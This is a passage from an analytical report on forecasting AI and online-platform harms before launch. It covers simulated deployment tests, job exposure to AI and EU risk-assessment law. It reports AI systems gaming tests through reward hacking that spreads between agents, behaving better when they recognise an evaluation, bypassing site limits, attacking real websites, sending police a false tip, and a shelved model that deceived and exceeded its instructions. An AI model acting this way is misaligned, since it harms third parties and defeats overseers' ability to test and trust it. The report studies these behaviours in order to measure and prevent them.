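The simulation beat the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed little. This is expected, since a forecast of no change is hard to beat when rates barely change, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. The simulation also predicted slight falls in emotional reliance and reinforced delusions, and both rose. These are two of the categories OpenAI has most reason to forecast correctly after the lawsuits of 2025.

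The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation underestimated its rate by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that the audit works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI had this method, and the audit found it when the team later ran a simulated release of that model. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it is only a modest test of an audit meant to catch unexpected behaviour.

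The team registered its first set of forecasts with an outside archive on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the "no change" forecast. The second initially appeared to beat the difficult prompts comfortably (p = 0.006), but the team then found an error in how it had calculated the rates for those prompts. After correction, the advantage was borderline (p = 0.047), and the paper says the result should not count as confirmation. Few developers have published the failures of their own forecasts in this much detail.

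### Simulator errors and changes in use

A forecast based on old conversations can fail for two reasons. The simulated setting may differ from the real product, or people may use the new model differently. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4 itself. The kinds of conversation were then the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the simulator. They isolated the effect of changed use by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to old and new conversations. The two errors multiply:

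forecast ÷ true rate = (simulated rate, old conversations ÷ simulated rate, new conversations) × (simulated rate, new conversations ÷ true rate)

If the simulator produces some problem at half its real rate, and usage has changed so that the old conversations provoke it twice as often as new ones, the two errors will cancel and the forecast will look exactly right by accident.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the 21-fold miss, came mainly from the simulator. The team estimates that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. It suspects that the main cause of the simulator's errors was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and it has since fixed that difference.

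This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator but can't make people use a new model the way they used the old one. However, the finding comes from successive versions of one product, released a few months apart, and according to the paper it is not evidence about a model with much greater abilities. The true failure rate also changes while a model is in use. In a typical category, it varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also editing ChatGPT's standing instructions during that time.

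Simulation is harder for agents, which may use software tools hundreds of times in one task. Each tool's response depends on the state of files and servers at that moment, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another language model, acting as judge, tried to tell the real continuation of a session from a simulated one. It mistook the basic simulator's version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it was that day, past tool responses and a read-only network connection, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. The simulated failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also similar to those in the real sessions, which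 a simulation's ability to fool one judge does not guarantee.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also skew results, because the model may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this had already happened in alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deceiving or working against the people in charge. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, the rate of such behaviour fell to zero, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal sense of being tested.

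Williams and colleagues measured the problem in three ways on GPT-5.2. First, they asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, and often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Second, they measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, which happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. Third, they measured how often the model reasoned about who was overseeing it, which ranged from 62% to 76% in the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use.

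In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is the method's most convincing result, because the gap between traditional tests and real use is so wide. However, two of the measures rely on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss a model that noticed the test without mentioning it. In an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant reported that models in real use also start to suspect a test when a tool throws an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

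### Checks by outsiders and by OpenAI

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. As a substitute, the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with three of its models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were correct about which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate analysis, 95% of forecasts from WildChat were within about a factor of eleven of the true rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, and an outside group could use the method to compare companies. But WildChat's conversations are at least two years old and were all with OpenAI's models, so the forecasts may be worse for other companies' products.

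OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced in June that the company had begun using the method in its safety reviews. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI expected forbidden sexual content to appear in 0.07% of Sol's replies, up 40% from 0.05% for GPT-5.5, and bad responses on mental health in 0.02%, down about 40% from 0.03%. It judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. Only these two changes passed its test for statistical significance. The test was lenient, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category, so ten categories with no real change would produce one false alarm on average.

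The simulator had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the typical error was only 1.2-fold. But the improvements had changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after the model's release. This left out the fifth step, which turns a test result into a forecast that can be proved wrong. OpenAI promised to prioritize such comparisons in future. A simple solution would be to keep running the old simulator alongside the new one until the results are in.

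### What both methods miss

Neither method can predict the effects of a use that doesn't exist yet. Old conversations contain few requests for things the old model could not do, and people tend to learn what a new model can do by trying it. A new feature can also lead to uses that old conversations don't show. For example, OpenAI could not have used text conversations from 2023 to predict how people would respond to a realistic voice.

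Attackers make this problem harder because they adapt to the model they are attacking. The hostile prompts in last month's conversations are mostly ones that seemed worth trying on last month's model. If the new model resists them, the replay will show an improvement, but attackers will look for something else. Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that attackers do not learn from failure. When Schwarzer and Niekum used only the mildest kind of attack in the small test and stronger kinds in the larger one, the squared error of the forecast more than quadrupled.

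Some failures are also too rare to show up in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour, but they could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. That limit assumes the audit would catch any kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. In a billion replies, a problem just below the limit would occur almost 29,000 times.

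The straight-line forecast is meant for failures of this sort, and Jones and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers build their test sets from past use. This would combine the realistic prompts of one method with the other's ability to estimate rarer failures. Williams and colleagues propose something similar for future versions, replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the uneven sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for severe failures and still estimate how common they are, without access to a model's internals. Its estimates apply to a stated distribution of prompts, so their accuracy in practice depends on how closely that distribution resembles what people type. None of these methods would reveal a kind of failure that no prompt in the sample triggers.

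Both methods also judge one reply at a time, so they can miss a harm, such as growing loneliness, that builds up over months of acceptable replies. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns of a conversation did not noticeably improve their estimates, but they were estimating how often a single reply is bad. Agents can cause similar cumulative harm much faster. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because a check that approves each step separately can miss their combined effect.

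## How can developers forecast effects that single responses do not show?

A chatbot could answer every question acceptably and still lead companies to hire fewer junior programmers. Grading its replies would not reveal this, because the effect depends on what employers do once everyone can use the chatbot. Other effects arise when AI agents copy one another, or when rival laboratories hurry to match a new model. Forecasts of such effects are harder to check than forecasts of failure rates, and sometimes impossible to check.

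### The forecasters OpenAI consulted before GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch might speed up the race between AI laboratories. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, the publicity and the way of selling the model would affect this "acceleration risk". The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's.

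OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six, so nobody can observe what the longer delay would have done. The report also gives only the direction of the predicted effects, so a reader can't tell whether the forecasters thought a delay would slow the race by a week or a year.

OpenAI could have made part of the exercise checkable by asking the forecasters about the launch it actually chose. For example, they could have estimated how many months a rival would need to match GPT-4 on a named set of tests. An accurate estimate would have shown that they understood the competition, but not that they were right about the delay.

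OpenAI wrote that recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement does little to limit publicity when a product is new and easy to use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a "research preview" and which became famous within weeks.

Forecasts with a deadline are easier to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record on earlier questions) to forecast AI's progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. One question is weak evidence about anyone's skill, but people who underestimate what a model will be able to do will probably misjudge its effects as well. The institute's newer expert panel, which began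 in 2025, asks about effects, such as how much of Americans' working time will involve AI. Its main forecast on that subject is for 2030, so nobody can score it yet.

### How researchers scored jobs for exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early estimate of AI's effect on work. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The team used a database that divides 1,016 American occupations into 19,265 tasks, and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality.

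A task counted as directly exposed (E1) if ChatGPT or a similar tool was enough, and as indirectly exposed (E2) if somebody would first have to build extra software around the model. People labelled the work activities behind the tasks, and GPT-4 labelled the tasks themselves. The main score for an occupation is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 are the shares of its tasks in each group. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed, five are indirectly exposed and three are not exposed at all. Its β is 0.2 + 0.25, or 45%. The table compares this invented job with the human raters' averages and with the share of American workers for whom about half or more of the job is exposed.

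| What counts as exposed | Invented job | Average occupation | Workers with half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 20% | 14% | 3% |
| Direct plus half of indirect (β) | 45% | 30% | 19% |
| Direct plus all indirect | 70% | 46% | 49% |

The headline figure of 19% depends heavily on counting indirect exposure at one half. The labels are also uncertain. People and GPT-4 agreed on about two-thirds of them, and most raters knew language models much better than they knew the jobs. Barbers came out as fairly exposed because the method did not account for how much each task matters to the job.

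None of the three figures is a forecast of job losses. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they did not predict how quickly companies would adopt the technology, and their measure does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. Suppose a firm has ten copywriters who spend 40% of their time on exposed tasks. If the software halves that time, eight people can do the same work. But if the lower cost brings in 25% more work, the firm still needs all ten, and the exposure score is the same either way.

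### What happened to young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) compared the β scores with the monthly payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees, dividing occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15%.

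Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose 6%. Employment of young workers lagged because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

The exposure scores were a good guide to which occupations would stop hiring young people. They could not have predicted the difference between young and old, because programmers aged 23 and 45 get the same score. Data on how people use AI did better here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's figures on whether people hand a task over to Claude or work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and the link weakened steadily with age. But these figures come from real use, so nobody had them before the models were released.

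It is still unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, and when the researchers allowed for education, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. In another sample of firms, it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The most and least exposed occupations had also followed different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The researchers call their results descriptive.

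Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the French effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI explains the decline in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reported that Canadian youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general slowdown.

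As a warning, the 2023 scores identified the right occupations in two of the three countries but did not cover age, timing or the number of jobs. OpenAI could not have seen the change in its own chat logs, and the American researchers needed records from a payroll company to detect it.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Researchers can build a population of AI agents and watch it, though they can't run an experiment on a whole labour market. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task.

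Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, and in most of the experiments this record showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

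The table gives results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
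| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning about the faulty test | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

A developer who tested this model on its own would expect about seven cheats in a hundred tasks, but could get more than ninety when it worked in a team. Catching the cheat helped less than one might hope, because other agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass. Cheating also carried over to new problems. Later in the same conversation, with no one else's work in view, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

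Testers could find some of these effects with a single agent. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when they were given that sentence. A tester could also discover the copying by showing a single agent an invented record, as Vaid did in many of the experiments. Laboratories could add this to their pre-release tests with little effort.

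Only the network experiment shows how far cheating can spread. Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256, in which each could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. No code carried a label. On the first problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the honest agents said nothing. It reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

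The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the free agents, but 11% of the free agents cheated straight away, so it cannot have started all of the cheating. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Watching others fail may therefore have been enough to start cheating in several places at once. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even with a planted cheater in the network. The experiments show that cheating can spread, but nobody could yet use them to predict how far it would spread in a particular company's system.

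The model matters as much as the task. When the record held no accepted cheat, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. When it held one, those shares rose to 86% and 58%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since an earlier study that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

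### What a staged release can catch

A developer can also learn about the effects of wide use by releasing a model in stages. Typically, employees try it first, then some trusted customers, then a small share of the public, and finally everyone. Before each stage, the company should decide which measurements would make it stop.

How well this works depends on how the harm grows. Suppose a company plans to give an AI assistant to 100 million people and worries about three harms:

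- A sudden failure hurts one user in 100,000 each week.
- Dependence affects one user in 10,000, but only after twelve weeks.
- Each user's assistant deals with one other person's a week, chosen at random from the 100 million. If both run the new model, one such deal in a million goes badly wrong.

The table shows how many cases the company should expect at each stage. All the figures are invented.

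| Stage | Sudden failures | Dependence | Bad deals between two assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users for 1 week | 0.1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million users for 2 weeks | 20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 10 million users for 4 weeks | 400 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 million users for 26 weeks | 26,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 |

The sudden failure appears in the second stage, so the company can fix it before most people are exposed. Dependence takes longer to develop than the seven weeks before full release, so the earlier stages don't reveal it. The third harm occurs only when two users of the new model meet. If 1% of people have the model, only one encounter in 10,000 is between two users, so a small trial reveals a much smaller share of the harm than its share of users.

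The company could find the slow harm by giving the model to an early group for several months before releasing it more widely, and comparing that group with a similar one that does not have it. It could find the third harm by releasing the model to everyone in one town or firm, instead of to a scattered 1% of the public. Facebook did something like this by accident when it opened to one college after another, which later let economists measure its effect on students' mental health.

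Neither change would expose every harm. Attackers and publishers still have little reason to adapt to a trial in one town. Employers may also cut hiring less in a small trial than they would if they expected their competitors to adopt the tool. Only full release shows these effects, so the company has to keep measuring after the release and remain able to reverse it.

Monitoring can find events far too rare for any test before release to catch. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search through Anthropic's records for cases where a model reached the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs. But Anthropic searched the records after the attacks, and the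 search could succeed only because Anthropic knew what to look for.

### Real websites and a shelved model

The first stage of a release can itself do harm outside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further incidents, some on American government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that these actions had minimal real-world effects.

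Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case." The police marked it as spam. According to Fortune, they later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

One false tip wastes a few minutes. But suppose, again with invented figures, that agents performed 100 million tasks on websites every day and one in 100,000 ended in a false report. Public bodies would then receive 1,000 false reports a day. Anthropic's label of "minimal" describes what happened at the scale of its own tests and is not an estimate of what would happen in wide use.

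*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites, but it may also make the tests less realistic, so the company would learn later how its agents behave on real sites.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and how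 it reported its own actions. Both evaluations concern a model's conduct over a whole task, which graders can easily miss when they look at single replies.

When OpenAI released the sycophantic update in April 2025, its testers had only a feeling that something was off. This time OpenAI had measured the risk, and it gave up a planned launch because of the figures. The decision shows that commercial incentives do not always determine what a company does.

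Nobody knows whether the model would have done much harm, and probably nobody ever will, for the same reason that nobody can score the forecast about delaying GPT-4. OpenAI can still check whether the two evaluations predict behavior in real use. It could compare the scores of models it has released, including GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with how often each one exceeds its instructions or misreports its actions. If the models that score worse also behave worse with customers, poor scores are a sound reason to hold a model back.

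## Do laws that require risk assessment before launch improve foresight?

OpenAI decided for itself what to measure before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Large online platforms in the European Union have less choice, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires them to assess their risks every year and before they launch certain new features.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

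Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess "systemic risks" arising from their design, operation or use. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* lists the main categories, which include illegal content, violations of fundamental rights, and harm to elections, public health and people's mental wellbeing. It also describes the concept of systemic risk as still elusive.

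The assessment must be specific to the service and consider how severe and probable each risk is. According to PPC Land's *systemic risk*, it must also account for differences in region and language, a check that Facebook needed in Myanmar. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. An independent auditor checks compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

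A new feature needs its own assessment before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. The company makes that judgment first, so if it overlooks a danger, it may conclude that no assessment is needed.

The threshold of 45 million users leaves another gap, because new products are exempt until they are already large. That is about the point where Collingridge thought change became expensive. Even if the law had existed in 2010, Instagram would not have owed the Commission an assessment that year. ChatGPT had been public for years before the Commission put it on the list, along with Reddit and Roblox, as Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports.

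### The published assessments

Platforms published their first assessments in late November 2024. X's *TIUC DSA SRA Report 2023* (2023) describes the service as it was around 31 July 2023, so outsiders could first read it sixteen months later. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, notes that Meta sorted the law's categories into seven risks for Facebook and added one of its own, for deceptive and misleading content. A list like this makes it harder to leave out elections, as Facebook's 2012 share filing did, but it doesn't help anyone judge how large each risk is.

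The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) criticised the platforms for saying too little about risks from their own design, and for giving too little data to check whether their safeguards worked. The Commission and national regulators were more positive in their first joint report, which found "massive risks" but considered the platforms' management of them generally effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*. The joint report relied on data from the platforms, however. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, explains that regulators had searched the assessments for the most prominent and recurrent risks, which would not show whether a company's estimates were right.

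The European Commission checked the risk estimates of one company, the online marketplace Temu, and fined it €200 million in May 2026. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that a testing organisation bought products from the site and found that a "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had identified the risk of illegal goods but seriously underestimated how often customers would come across them. It had used general information about online shopping and had not properly examined how its recommendations and paid influencers might spread these goods. The announcement gives neither Temu's estimate nor the exact failure rates, so outsiders can't work out how far off Temu was.

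The Commission has made a similar complaint about Meta, though not yet in a final decision. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that the Commission called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of their number. Meta's own staff had estimated the number on Instagram years earlier.

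### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, according to EUbusiness' *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* reports that TikTok had not assessed the scheme's risks before launching it.

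The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April, and TikTok suspended the rewards straight away. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok agreed to withdraw the scheme for good and not to replace it with another that had the same effect. The Commission made these promises legally binding on 5 August.

The case took 105 days, compared with about two years for Facebook's change to its ranking of civic and health posts. TikTok Lite is therefore the best evidence that a duty to assess can change a product early, but it doesn't show that the duty improved TikTok's foresight, because TikTok skipped the assessment. Paying people to keep watching is an obvious way to encourage compulsive use, but the scheme ended before anyone could measure how much harm it would do, so the prediction has to be graded "unknown".

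### Grok's image editing

The Commission had no such head start with Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Independent reports that a feature letting X's users alter photographs of real people launched on 29 December 2025. Two days later Elon Musk, who controls X, posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, separately estimated how many were sexualised.

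| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| Who counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| Estimated images of children | None given | 23,000 |

CCDH based its figure for children on 101 images in its sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages would widen that range. CCDH also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so its 3 million is not a count of illegal images. Nor is CCDH a neutral party, because Musk sued it in 2023 over earlier research. But the newspaper used a different method and also reached a figure in the millions.

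*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that none of X's three annual risk assessments mentioned Grok. The earliest describes the service before Grok existed, so only the later omissions count against X. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X may have sent the European Commission a separate assessment before launching Grok's features, but none has become public. The Commission is investigating whether it did, among other things, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026).

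"Low risk" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify a rate. If X had instead predicted that Grok would sexualise a child in fewer than one image in 10,000, CCDH's sample should have contained at most two such images on average, but it contained 101. The harm was also easy to foresee. One website had hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos by 2023, and Grok gave everyone on X a simpler tool.

X limited the feature to paying users after about ten days, and a week later said Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The limits did not initially cover Grok's own app and website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that sexual deepfakes were still available on Grok.com in June. It also reports that SpaceX, which had by then absorbed Grok's maker xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok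 at more than €460 million in its share offering filing. That estimate covered the cost to shareholders and was published after the harm had occurred.

The EU case was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. In a separate matter, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading design, poor advertising transparency and giving researchers too little data (see SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*). Britain similarly requires companies to update a risk assessment before making significant changes to a service. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been running since 12 January, and in October Ofcom began deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

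### Addictive design

The Commission's newest findings concern features that people have used for years. In February 2026 it provisionally concluded that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users on "autopilot", which TikTok called "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made similar findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU*).

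In November the European Commission turned to TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to someone who watches them. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

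These findings are all preliminary, so the companies can still rebut them. The mechanism is plausible, but audits mostly failed to support the claim that YouTube radicalised its typical viewer, which was also plausible. The Commission's complaint about the assessment is easier to prove than the harm, because the Commission only has to show that TikTok did not examine the risks properly.

### Duties on AI developers

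The EU's AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Three American states have passed laws that make large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they will assess and limit severe risks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The details of New York's law below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of Illinois's audits from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

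| Rules | Prediction that someone can check later | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Only of when models will reach a higher level of risk | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but developers must disclose how far they used outside testers |
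| New York, RAISE Act | No | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently not | Yes | Every year from 2028 |

Unusually, the EU code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and a regulator could score these estimates for accuracy. But they cover what a model will be able to do, not what will happen when people use it, and the public may never see them. None of these rules requires a developer to predict how often a released model will misbehave, a prediction OpenAI made voluntarily for GPT-5.6 Sol.

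California's law also leaves out most harms that appear only at scale. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand separate suicides, no single incident would come near that threshold. The EU code comes closer to covering such harms because it asks companies to report serious incidents, including individual deaths and serious harm to mental health, but a company must first find out that its model played a part.

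An auditor can check whether a developer kept the promises in its framework. This would catch a company that skipped its own tests, but not one whose tests overlooked a harm. OpenAI could have passed such an audit in April 2025, when it had no release test for sycophancy.

### Defensive paperwork

Critics of these duties expect companies to produce long, vague documents that protect them from regulators, and there is good evidence that this happens. Temu wrote about its industry instead of its own site, and the American impact statements that Culhane examined were mostly vague. Fining companies for leaving out a risk, but not for listing one that never appears, also encourages exhaustive lists like those in securities filings.

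When the Commission fined Temu, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said, "Risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises." The fine supports the critics' description of companies' assessments, but also shows that a regulator can punish inadequate ones. The Commission could do this because it had a dated assessment to compare with its own test purchases. Where outsiders can't collect data, an assessment is much harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, says X blocked its research on sexualised AI images, according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

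### Do such duties discourage research?

The other objection is that a company forced to disclose its risks will prefer not to know about them. On 15 September 2021, the day after the Wall Street Journal published Instagram's research on teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior colleagues that he was considering whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems and drew less criticism. Javier Olivan, an executive, replied that leaks would continue but that trying to understand the problems was the responsible thing to do. The emails became public through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta.

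Current and former employees told Congress in 2025 that Meta's lawyers had screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022.

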